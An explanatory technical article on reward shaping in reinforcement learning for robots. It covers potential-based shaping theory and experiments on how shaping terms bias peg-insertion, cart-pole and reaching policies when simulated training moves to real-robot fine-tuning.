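# Removing shaping rewards when a simulation-trained policy is fine-tuned on real data

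## What are shaping rewards, and why are they used in simulation and dropped on real data?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of a numerical score, the reward. A shaping reward is an extra score that engineers add during training to speed up learning, although they do not want the behaviour it scores for its own sake. In robotics, engineers often train a control program in a physics simulator with shaping rewards, then set those rewards to zero and continue training on a small amount of data from the real machine. Both the shaping rewards and the quality of the simulator affect what the program learns in simulation and what happens to that learning during training on real data.

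### States, actions, policies and critics

Pushing a peg into a hole with a robot arm is a standard task in robotic assembly. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng et al., 2026) uses a version with five hole shapes and four clearances, from 2 mm down to 0.02 mm. The *state* of the arm and peg at each moment includes the joint positions, the peg's position relative to the hole and the forces between them. An *action* here is a small shift or rotation of the gripper's target point. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state and action determine the next state, up to chance. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. In this field it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's parameters.

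The learner receives a reward after each action and tries to maximise the *discounted return*, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the only reward is a 1 when the peg is fully inserted, after which the attempt ends. With γ = 0.99, success on step 51 gives a return of 0.61, and success on step 101 gives 0.37. So even a reward given only for success favours finishing sooner.

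The expected return from a state, under a given policy, is the *value* of that state. The learner does not know these values, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Lee, 2026) describes how the two networks work together. The critic learns to match a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times its own estimate for the next state. If the target is higher than the critic's estimate for the current state, the action went better than expected and the algorithm makes it more probable; if the target is lower, the algorithm makes it less probable. The critic's estimates therefore depend on the reward it was trained on, and they become wrong when that reward changes.

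### The shaped reward

The *true reward*, r, also called the task reward, measures what the designer wants. In the peg task, it is 1 if the peg reaches the required depth and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero on almost every step, which makes it hard to learn from. REINFORCE, the simplest learning rule for policies, runs a batch of attempts and makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. If no attempt in the batch succeeds, every return is zero and the policy does not change. An untrained arm that gets the peg in once in 10,000 attempts would learn nothing from about 99% of batches of 100 attempts.

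Shaping supplies feedback in the meantime. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, trace the technique to animal training, where supplemental rewards make a problem easier to learn. In symbols, the *shaped reward* is

r + Σ wᵢFᵢ

where each Fᵢ is a *shaping term*, such as a score for bringing the peg closer to the hole, and wᵢ is its weight. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, defines shaping by how engineers use the two parts: the learner trains on the sum, while they still judge its performance by r alone. A reward that replaces r outright is not shaping in this sense.

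Ma and colleagues' reward for the peg fits the formula well. Three of its terms score horizontal alignment, rotation and depth. Each has the form 1 / (exp(kd) + b + exp(−kd)), where d is the error, k sets how steeply the score falls and b adjusts its peak. With b = 0, the score is 0.5 at zero error and 0.13 when kd reaches 2. The depth term is also multiplied by two factors, one that shrinks as the peg moves sideways from the hole and one that is zero until the peg has turned to roughly the right angle, so lowering the peg adds little reward until it is in line. They added these factors because earlier rewards, which combined alignment and insertion into one distance, encouraged the arm to press down too soon.

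The next terms are two bonuses for partial insertion, two penalties on large or abrupt actions, and a bonus for success. Only the success bonus is the true reward. The penalties are *regularisation terms*, which concern how the arm moves more than whether it succeeds, and engineers may have reasons to keep them when they drop the shaping rewards.

The weights don't have to be constant. The reward in *HydroShear* (2026), another simulated insertion study, multiplies its distance term by 10 when the peg is at the height of the socket but off to one side, and by 1 otherwise. The formula still holds if we count this multiplier as part of Fᵢ.

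Setting every wᵢ to 0 removes the shaping terms and leaves only r. *Support2Sim* (2026) defines both a dense and a sparse reward for a pick-and-place task. The *dense* reward, which gives feedback on most steps, rises through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport, release and success. The sparse reward is 1 for success at the final step and 0 otherwise, "with no shaping or penalties". Removing shaping is mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the shaping is *potential-based*, meaning that F is the discounted change in some fixed score of states. The distance terms of Ma and colleagues do not have that form.

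### Why the simulator invites shaping

A simulator has to track the position of every object and the forces at every contact to advance the physics by one step. The distances in the peg formula are therefore readily available and exact. Lee lists contact forces, object pose and exact link velocities among the quantities that a simulator often exposes and a physical robot cannot measure directly. These are usually called *privileged information*.

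Trials are also quick to run in simulation. For *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025) collected 25 million simulated steps of random motion as background data for hammering and pushing tasks. Their real arm took five commands a second, so collecting the same data on it would take about 58 days of continuous running. Fast trials let an engineer try one set of reward weights, see the arm behave badly, and try another. Shaping is still useful where random motion almost never succeeds, because without it most of the extra trials would earn zero reward.

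### Why real data favours a plain reward

The peg formula requires the exact positions of the peg and the hole, which nobody has on a real workbench. Ma and colleagues located the hole by guiding the arm by hand, and this kind of calibration has some error. In the physical peg task of *PAKT* (2026), the peg can also shift slightly in the gripper, so its exact position is unknown even when the gripper's is known. If the estimated hole position is off by 1 mm, a reward term for closeness to the hole is largest 1 mm away from the real hole. With a clearance of 0.02 mm, a peg at that point is pressed against the rim.

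Success is much easier to measure. A switch at the bottom of the hole could detect it, or a person could watch for it. In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) reset the objects and assigned the 0/1 reward by hand in all three of their real-robot tasks. A trained classifier can also assign the reward. *WoVR* (2026) describes a small network that learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability of success, which is then converted to a reward of 0 or 1. Its inputs are images from a learned world model rather than a camera. A classifier makes mistakes, but it only has to detect success, which is simpler than measuring half a dozen distances at every step.

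Some papers drop shaping rewards for reasons other than measurement. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) uses a 0/1 reward for real-world fine-tuning to minimize reward engineering and keep the method independent of the task. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) trains its final policy only on the sparse reward because agents trained with dense rewards tend to overfit to the shaping terms.

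A dense reward is still possible on real data. Yin and colleagues kept one for their task of inserting a table leg into a hole. The reward was a bonus for success minus 100 times the squared distance between leg and hole in metres, so an error of 5 cm along one axis reduced the reward by 0.25. Cameras measured the positions with the help of colour or printed markers. The test of success allowed an error of nearly 1 cm on each axis, which probably explains why camera estimates were accurate enough. They describe computing dense rewards from raw images as an important limitation of their method.

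More recent work tries to learn the dense signal instead. *DenseReward* (2026) adds a learned progress score to the success reward and reports results as good as or better than those with the sparse reward, though on a simulated benchmark. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a network to tell successful past attempts from failed ones and rewards the policy for resembling the successes. It reports faster fine-tuning than with the sparse reward, including on physical robots. Dropping the shaping terms is therefore optional, and the case for it is strongest where the instruments are poor and the tolerances are tight.

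### The pipeline

In its standard form the procedure has four steps.

1. Engineers train a policy, and usually a critic, in simulation on r + Σ wᵢFᵢ.
2. They copy the policy's parameters to the learner that will run on the real robot, sometimes together with the critic or with stored simulated data.
3. They set every wᵢ to zero. This moment is *the switch*.
4. The real robot makes attempts, and the learner goes on adjusting the policy on r alone. This is *fine-tuning*.

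Actual systems depart from this scheme, which affects how to interpret their results. Yin and colleagues transferred the policy, a learned dynamics model and a frozen copy of the simulated values, but restarted the critic from random parameters and used no simulated data on the real robot. They also kept their dense reward instead of removing it. Wu and colleagues did use a 0/1 reward on the robot, and simulated attempts made up a quarter of each training batch. But they trained a separate policy there and used the one from simulation only to propose alternative actions. Their system reached 100% success on all three tasks after 20 to 42 minutes of training. This result supports using simulation to help real-world training, but it is weak evidence about whether a shaped policy can keep learning after its shaping terms are removed.

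Fine-tuning differs from *zero-shot transfer*, which means deploying the simulated policy unchanged. An unchanged policy has stopped learning, so it no longer uses any reward. Zero-shot transfer is sometimes enough. A single policy that Ma and colleagues trained on one simulated hexagonal hole succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks that were not in its training. In the five tasks of Yin and colleagues, however, zero-shot transfer performed poorly, as did six established methods for making simulated policies transfer. Fine-tuning with their method brought hammering and pushing to 100% success within an hour and insertion to 70% within two hours. Fine-tuning is for cases like these, where no setting of the simulator matches the real contact between the parts.

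### Two changes at once

When training switches from simulation to real data, the reward changes from r + Σ wᵢFᵢ to r, and the dynamics change from simulated to real at the same time or nearly so. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) lists reward and dynamics as separate sources of transfer problems, along with differences in what the robot observes and how it executes actions. The *dynamics gap* is the difference in how the simulator and the real world respond to the same action in the same state. The survey measures the overall gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in reality, which doesn't show how much each source contributes. Separating the effects of reward and dynamics also requires testing the shaped reward with real dynamics and r alone with simulated dynamics.

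| | Shaped reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated dynamics** | Training before the switch | Isolates the change of reward |
| **Real dynamics** | Isolates the change of dynamics | Fine-tuning after the switch |

Suppose the arm succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and in 40% of its first real ones after the switch. The missing shaping terms may not be the cause, because Yin and colleagues saw sharp early drops with ordinary fine-tuning methods that kept the same reward throughout.

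A policy trained with shaping rewards in simulation and then fine-tuned without them on real data may be biased, because the shaped reward may have favoured different behaviour from the true one. For instance, if success ends the attempt, an arm that hovers in perfect alignment over the hole may collect more shaped reward than an arm that inserts the peg.

Another question is whether removing the shaping rewards itself harms learning. The critic's value estimates still include those rewards at first, and the policy's next updates depend on these estimates. Lee warns that abrupt reward changes can shift the critic's targets during learning.

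The remaining question is whether the policy recovers, meaning that within the available real data it reaches the true-reward performance of a comparable policy that shaping did not bias. An unbiased policy can still get worse at the switch, and a biased one can recover if enough of its real attempts succeed for the true reward to reinforce them.

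## When does a shaping term change which policy is best?

The arm hovering over the hole is one step from the goal, with γ = 0.9. It can finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt from start to stop), or stay where it is, which gives no reward. Under the true reward, finishing now is worth 1, finishing after a delay of k steps is worth 0.9ᵏ, and hovering forever is worth 0.

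Suppose an engineer adds a bonus b for each step the arm spends near the goal. Hovering forever earns b + 0.9b + 0.81b + …, which sums to b/(1 − γ) = 10b, so hovering beats finishing once b exceeds 0.1. At b = 0.2, hovering is worth 2 and finishing is still worth 1. Hovering for k steps and then finishing earns 10b + 0.9ᵏ(1 − 10b). When b is above 0.1, this grows with k, so each further step of delay increases the return. A time limit does little to prevent this, since seven steps of hovering at b = 0.2 already earn 1.04, more than finishing immediately.

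The break-even bonus is (1 − γ) times the reward for success, so it shrinks as γ approaches 1. For a success reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.01. The alignment scores in the peg reward described earlier peak at 0.5 per step. With a weight of 1 and the same γ, an arm that collected that peak score forever would earn a discounted total of 50, far more than the success reward of 1.

### The theorem and its proof

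Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping never has this effect. If the *potential* Φ(s) is the fixed score of state s, the shaping term is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that every policy that is optimal for r + F is also optimal for r, and the reverse, whatever the dynamics.

The proof only requires adding up the shaping rewards. Suppose the arm passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards are

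(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later terms before the last. These pairs cancel, so after T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on where the arm started, so no later action changes it.

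Write Q(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following some policy. By the sum above, shaping lowers this return by Φ(s), whichever action comes first and whichever policy comes after. The same therefore holds for the best available policy:

Q\*_shaped(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within a state, every action loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. (A critic trained on the shaped reward carries this offset with it when the shaping stops.)

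In the hovering example, let Φ be 0.2 near the goal and 0 at the goal. Each step of hovering now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, and hovering forever gives a discounted return of −0.2. Finishing gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

| | Finish now | Hover for ever | Advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bonus of 0.2 per step | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Potential of 0.2 near the goal | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |

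The potential makes finishing less attractive than before because the arm has already received that potential. The step that brought it near the goal from a state with Φ = 0 added 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to its reward. The next step subtracts 0.2, which is also worth 0.18 when discounted back, so the two cancel. Potential-based shaping gives the learner some reward early, when it needs guidance, and takes it away later. An agent therefore cannot gain shaping reward by going in circles. A simulated bicycle did gain from circling in 1998, because its reward function rewarded progress and did not penalize retreat.

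### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential-based form, then there exist some dynamics and some true reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. People often call the potential-based form "necessary" because of this result. It is necessary for an engineer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the task, but a bonus without that form may do no harm in a particular task. For example, a bonus of 0.05 per step near the goal is not potential-based, and finishing is still the best policy.

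*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for a new reward to keep the same optimal policies in a single known environment. It does so if and only if there is a function Ψ of states such that, for every state and action, the expected new reward plus γΨ(s′) is at most Ψ(s), with equality for the actions that were optimal before and no others. In the hovering example, Ψ is 0 at the goal, so equality for finishing requires Ψ = 1 near the goal. Staying then gives b + 0.9, which is less than 1 only when b is below 0.1, the same threshold as in the direct calculation.

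This test depends on the dynamics, which differ between the simulator and the real robot. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards can have equal expected values for every action under one set of dynamics, yet under another set the second reward can take any expected values wherever the dynamics differ. They mention transfer from simulation to reality as an instance of this. Suppose a term is 1 when the peg slips in the gripper and −1 when it holds. If the simulated peg slips half the time, the term averages zero and changes nothing. If the real peg slips 80% of the time, the same term averages 0.6 per step. Setting the term to zero at the switch to real data avoids this problem on the real robot. Potential-based terms are safe both in simulation and on the real robot, since the proof above doesn't use the dynamics.

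The 1999 converse assumes that any state could follow any other, which is not true for robots. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) removes most of that assumption by allowing the engineer to know that certain transitions are impossible, as in a grid where only the positions of the walls are uncertain. Even with that knowledge, potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is the only additive kind that is always safe, provided that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Both converses, however, require safety for every possible true reward. An engineer who knows that the true reward is 1 for insertion and 0 otherwise needs safety only for that reward, and may be able to use terms that these theorems rule out.

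### How the guarantee fails in practice

The proof assumes that episodes never end. Real and simulated attempts do end, so the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. From a state with Φ = 0, the learner can take one of two exits. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000; the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

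Setting the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but explains that this fails because the same difference in potential can occur one step earlier, in the states just before the exits. In the hovering example, the goal already had Φ = 0, which is why the numbers were correct.

Time limits are easier to overlook because they can make any state the last one. Suppose the potential Φ is 2 near the goal, and the training code leaves it at 2 when time runs out. Finishing is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Hovering for the remaining n steps is worth 2 × 0.9ⁿ − 2, which is better than −1 when n is 6 or less, so the best policy within six steps of the limit is to hover. If the code sets the potential to zero at the cut-off, hovering is worth −2 and finishing is again better by 1. The same state can keep its usual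 potential in episodes that do not end there.

Another mistake is to leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which simply rewards progress. This equals the correct term plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a per-step bonus of the kind that caused hovering. With Φ = 2 near the goal and 0 at the goal, hovering now gives a reward of 0 per step and finishing gives −1. The mistake is hard to notice because it does harm only when the potentials are large.

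Some engineers would like the potential to depend on the action as well, so that it can give advice such as "push down now". The sum still cancels, but it leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose that, near the goal, finishing is worth 1 and waiting a step before finishing is worth 0.9. If finishing is given a potential of 0.3 and waiting 0.1, to favour finishing, the learned values become 0.7 and 0.8, and the recommended action now looks worse than waiting. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, note that the learner has to correct its final Q-values for such potentials. An algorithm that acts by comparing Q-values can do this just before it chooses an action. A separate policy network, which is what engineers usually copy to the robot, has no such step, so the correction has to be built into training. Forbes and colleagues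 also report that a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential over states, actions and time can change the optimal policy, a problem discovered seven years later.

### Policies that never reach the optimum

Everything so far concerns the best policy, which engineers rarely have. They stop training when the budget runs out, and the network may be unable to represent that policy.

A bonus of 0.05 per step leaves finishing optimal because hovering is worth only 0.5, but this assumes that the arm always succeeds when it tries. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, and that a failed attempt jams the peg and ends the episode. Trying is then worth 0.4, while hovering is still worth 0.5. The shaped reward therefore favours hovering early in training, when the arm is clumsy, and an arm that hovers gets no practice at insertion. If the network can never succeed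 more than 40% of the time, hovering is the better of the two policies available to it, even though reliable insertion is still the optimal policy overall. In this example, trying is worth more than hovering only if the bonus is below 0.1 times the probability of success, so the limit is lower for an arm that is still learning than for an expert.

Skalse and colleagues note that, since many algorithms may miss the global optimum, it may be wise to preserve the order of all policies and not just the set of the best ones. Potential-based shaping does this. The sum in the proof came to −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so shaping lowers every expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over starting states. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 theorem, concludes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. For the clumsy arm, with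 Φ = 0.2 near the goal, the shaped return is 0.2 for trying and −0.2 for hovering, so the difference is still 0.4, as it is under the true reward.

In simulation, the potential can therefore use privileged information, such as the exact position of the hole, even if the policy receives only camera images. The shaping term does not change the ranking of policies, including those that rely on images.

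Even when shaping preserves the order of policies, the policy that training ends with depends on the learner. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that a learner with a table of Q-values makes the same updates under potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if the potential Φ(s) were added to each initial Q-value for state s. For a broad class of action-selection rules, the two learners also behave identically. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a choice of initial Q-values for such a learner. Enough experience will correct a bad choice, but a short training run may end before that happens.

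Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid with the goal in the far corner. This should be the best guidance a potential can offer, since optimal actions earn a shaped reward of exactly zero and all others earn less. The optimal policy was the same in every run, but learners whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. When Q-values start at 1, every untried action looks better than it is, so the learner has to try them all. When they start at −1, the first action tried can end up with the highest Q-value even if it is not optimal.

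They also show that a smooth potential can penalize progress. When Φ is positive, a move that improves it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward. At γ = 0.9, going from a potential of 0.20 to 0.21 earns −0.011, so an arm that moves slowly towards the hole is penalized slightly at each step. These penalties balance out over the whole episode, but a learner near the start of training has only the rewards for individual steps to learn from, and may learn to avoid small forward moves.

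Neural networks add a further difficulty, because the theorem covers the decision problem, not the learning algorithm. Bahrpeyma cites another finding by Müller and Kudenko, that adding a constant to the potential measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning, even though in theory it doesn't affect the ranking of policies. A potential-based term therefore rules out a wrongly specified reward as the reason for a bad simulated policy, but the policy may still be bad because training was too short or the network too small.

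### Paying for means as if they were ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use a three-state model to study how small a badly formed shaping term can be and still do serious damage. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental goal state and a large number M in the terminal goal state. An agent can stay in either of the first two states or try to move to the next. A move from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, while a move from the instrumental goal always succeeds. From the terminal goal, the agent returns to the common state. They score a policy by its undiscounted average reward per step over an unlimited run.

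The best policy always moves and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is 0.97 when M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1.

If the training reward is M/20, here 5, at the instrumental goal and correct everywhere else, staying at that goal earns 5 per step. Moving round the cycle earns only about 1.03 per step, because the agent spends nearly all its time waiting in the common state. Staying therefore maximises the training reward, but it is the worst possible policy under the true reward. By a lemma in the proof, the agent stays whenever the reward at the instrumental goal exceeds εM/(1 + ε), which is only 0.99 here, about a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal.

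Their theorem is about wrong training rewards that conflate reward with value. Let V\*(s) be the value of a state under the best policy, measured relative to the average reward. A training reward *conflates* reward and value to degree β if, up to scaling and a constant, it equals (1 − β)r + βV\*. For any fixed minimum β above zero, a large enough M and a small enough ε make every policy that is optimal for the training reward earn −1. The conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient. For β = 0.1, that means ε below 0.033 and M above 900.

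The theorem shows that for each β there is an environment in which that much conflation is disastrous. In a fixed environment, however, a small enough β does no harm. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the break-even point is β ≈ 0.02 by the same lemma. "Slight conflation" is therefore dangerous only in some environments. According to Marklund and colleagues, these must have some states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and others with high value but poor reward that it can visit as often as it likes. Peg insertion comes close to this description. Success ends the episode, so the arm can collect the reward for it only once, and the position just above the hole is valuable, unrewarded and easy to occupy.

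The theorem from Marklund and colleagues does not prove that hand-written shaping leads to disaster. It applies regardless of where the reward came from, but it requires the reward to be an exact mixture of r and V\*, which a distance bonus will hardly ever be. They concede that the definition is probably too strict for real settings. The theorem also covers only a single three-state example with average reward, while most robot learning uses discounted reward and episodes that end. They discuss hand-written rewards only briefly before turning to rewards learned from human choices, remarking that hand-written rewards often reward means to an end in order to speed up learning, and that this may often produce conflation.

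The lemma only requires the reward in the intermediate state to be too high, so any bonus can meet that condition, whether or not it resembles V\*. The hovering arm is the discounted version of the same mechanism, in which success ends the episode instead of leading to a long wait.

Klassen notes that V\* is an excellent choice of potential in the 1999 theorem, since it reduces every optimal value in the shaped problem to zero. Yet the same function misleads the agent in the three-state model when it is used as a reward. Used that way, it rewards the agent on every step spent in a valuable state, whereas a potential rewards only the change in value. In the three-state model without discounting, those changes add up to zero over a full cycle and are zero for an agent that stays put, so staying at the instrumental goal still earns −1.

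## What do policies learn when a shaping term diverges from the true reward?

The circling bicycle mentioned earlier, which never reached its goal, comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) lists this case alongside a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and so learned to stand next to it and vibrate. These anecdotes show that a shaping term can mislead a policy, but not how often or how badly. Recent experiments measure the effect, and some find no harm.

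The policies in these experiments show three kinds of bias. Some stop short of the goal, some take a detour to it, and some reach it directly but move in a way that the true reward does not favour.

### Stopping short of the goal

The gated peg reward described earlier replaced an older design, the *keypoint reward*. The keypoint reward scores the average distance between four points along the peg's axis and where those points would be after full insertion. If the peg is upright and at the right angle, this average is √(d_xy² + d_z²), where d_xy is the sideways error and d_z is the height above the final position. Lowering the peg therefore raises the reward, whether or not there is a hole underneath.

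Ma and colleagues saw the result in training. When the policy failed to get the peg into a tight hole, it set the peg down beside the block containing the hole, near the right height. Suppose the hole is 25 mm deep and a peg beside the block stands 20 mm from the hole's axis. An aligned peg resting on the rim is 25 mm from its target, while the peg beside the block is 20 mm away. With the published settings and equal weights, the distance terms of the keypoint reward add up to 0.42 per step on the rim and 0.50 beside the block.

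The newer reward multiplies the depth score by exp(−100 d_xy), where d_xy is the peg's sideways offset in metres. At 20 mm this factor is 0.14, so the peg beside the block loses most of its depth reward. In the same example, the alignment and depth terms now add up to 1.15 per step on the rim and 0.60 beside the block.

Ma and colleagues compared the rewards on a simulated hexagonal hole with 0.1 mm of clearance, using three training runs per setting. They also tried the keypoint reward with a two-stage curriculum, which raised the target by 20 mm for the first half of training and then returned it to its original height.

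| Reward | Success with fingertip force sensing | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keypoint | Near 0% | 0% |
| Keypoint with curriculum | 96.5% | 45.9% |
| Separate terms with gates | 98.2% | 70.8% |

The curriculum result shows that the keypoint reward made the best policy harder to learn but did not change which policy was best. In its second half, the curriculum used the same target as the plain keypoint runs, yet the policy learned to insert the peg. A fully inserted peg earns 0.92 per step from the distance terms alone, plus bonuses for depth and success on every step that it stays in, so insertion was the better policy even under the keypoint reward. The plain runs never found it because setting the peg down beside the block was an easier improvement and did not lead to insertion.

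Ma and colleagues compared shaped rewards only with each other and did not train a policy on the success bonus alone. *Support2Sim* directly compared its dense reward with its sparse one. For each of four tasks with a simulated arm, it trained one policy on each reward for about three million steps and kept everything else the same. The tasks were placing a banana on a box, stacking a box, moving a marker and moving a box off an upturned bowl.

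Neither policy completed any task in 128 test attempts. The dense-reward policy reached the object in all four tasks. It lifted the banana and held it for a second in 119 of 128 attempts, but never placed it on the box. In the other three tasks, it stopped before grasping. The sparse-reward policy did not reach any objects, although a quarter of its training attempts began with the object in the gripper. The tasks were feasible, since policies that imitated 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task, half of them with added noise, succeeded in 91% of attempts on average.

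The dense-reward policy may have stopped before the grasp because closing the gripper can add little reward. Good alignment with the object scores up to about 3.85 and a grasp starts at 4, so the gain may be as little as 0.15. A clumsy attempt can also disturb the objects, which brings a penalty. As with the hovering arm that often jammed the peg, waiting can be the better choice for a policy that is still bad at the next step, even though success scores 10. *Support2Sim* does not test this explanation, and three million training steps may also have been too few. The dense-reward policy still got further than the sparse-reward one, so the experiment gives no reason to think that shaping made things worse.

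Exploration bonuses can also keep an agent from reaching its goal. Forbes and colleagues describe an agent that earned reward for seeing things it could not predict and became stuck watching a screen of random images. They developed a way to convert such bonuses into a potential-based form. In two simulated grid tasks, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and some versions also sped up training. The harm in these tasks came from the form of the bonus, and the agent could still benefit from the guidance.

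### Taking a detour

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) trained a controller to swing up and balance a freely swinging pole attached to a cart on a rail (a cart-pole). All the training took place on the real machine, so no gap between simulated and real dynamics could affect the results. They used costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. A normal step costs 0.01. While the cart is near the middle of the rail, shaping reduces this cost as the pole rises, down to 0 when the pole is upright.

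Almost all of their runs went through a phase they call the windmill, in which the cart spins the pole at increasing speed. With the cart in the middle, a pole turning at constant speed receives an average penalty of 0.005 per step, half as much as a pole hanging still. Spinning is therefore an improvement on hanging still, but it leads towards higher speeds, while balancing requires the pole to stop.

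With the standard network, all five runs found a good balancing policy within 120 episodes, or about 40 minutes of practice. A much smaller network stayed in the windmill phase, spinning the pole, for about 200 episodes. One of its two runs first left the phase after episode 334, so stopping that run at episode 300 would have produced a spinning policy. Shaping may not be the only cause, because the unshaped cost in the same study is also zero whenever the pole passes near the top with the cart in the middle.

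A policy can also keep taking longer than necessary after training ends. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three rewards for a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target.

| Name | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 in the target, minus the distance elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
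| Contact | 1 in the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip is almost at rest in the target |

Researchers trained 30 policies with each reward on an easy version of the task and another 30 on a hard version with a smaller target. The guiding reward gave the fastest learning, and the minimum-time reward gave the slowest and most variable. But the final minimum-time policies reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed in the target longer.

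Other results from the same experiment count against reading this as strong evidence that the distance term makes policies slow. When Vasan and colleagues scored all the policies by the guiding reward, the minimum-time policies matched the guiding-reward policies on the easy version and beat them on the hard one. Training with the guiding reward had therefore failed to find the best policy for that reward.

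The effect of shaping is easier to see by comparing the guiding and contact rewards, because the guiding reward is the contact reward plus a distance term and the episodes have the same length. When scored by the contact reward, the policies trained on it did as well as the guiding-reward policies or slightly better, so the distance term did little harm by this measure. Both groups did much worse than the minimum-time policies, whose training also differed in when an episode ended. This may be because an arm that reaches the target in 50 steps spends the other 950 steps of a fixed-length episode there, so most of its data is about staying at the target.

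Vasan and colleagues repeated the comparison between guiding and minimum-time rewards on two physical robot arms that learned from camera images. Here the guiding reward depended on how much of the image the target filled and how well centred it was. The minimum-time policies were only slightly faster. Overall, these experiments are good evidence for ending the episode at the goal, but weaker evidence that shaping causes lasting detours.

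### Preferring a style of motion

Lange and colleagues worried that their shaping term would favour a policy that gains some height quickly over one that starts slowly but is upright sooner, because the first might have a lower average cost. They therefore repeated the training with an unshaped cost of 0.01 per step until the pole is within a set margin of upright and the cart is near the middle, and 0 after that. They also did two unshaped runs that started with a recording of one successful episode.

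| | Shaped | Unshaped | Unshaped, one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Episode that produced the best policy | 93 | 162 | 72 and 107 |
| Steps until the pole was steady | 66 | 68 | 67 and 60 |
| Mean deviation while balancing | 1.56° | 2.20° | 1.58° and 1.48° |

The first two columns give averages over the successful runs. The shaped policies steadied the pole as fast as the unshaped ones, so the bias that Lange and colleagues feared did not appear in their measurements. Shaping also made learning faster and more reliable. The unshaped run that failed never found the upright position in 300 episodes. A single demonstration removed most of the disadvantage of learning without shaping, so shaping probably helped here mainly by leading the controller to the goal early. With so few runs, the measurements could have missed a small bias in the swing.

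Shaping seemed to affect how the policies balanced. By the published formula, the unshaped cost is zero anywhere within about 66° of upright, so a policy gains nothing by holding the pole straighter than it needs to. The shaped cost keeps falling until the pole is vertical. Two of the four successful unshaped runs had mean deviations of 2.64° and 3.25°, while the shaped runs ranged from 1.25° to 1.69°. In this case, shaping added a preference for a vertical pole, which the engineers wanted and the unshaped cost left out.

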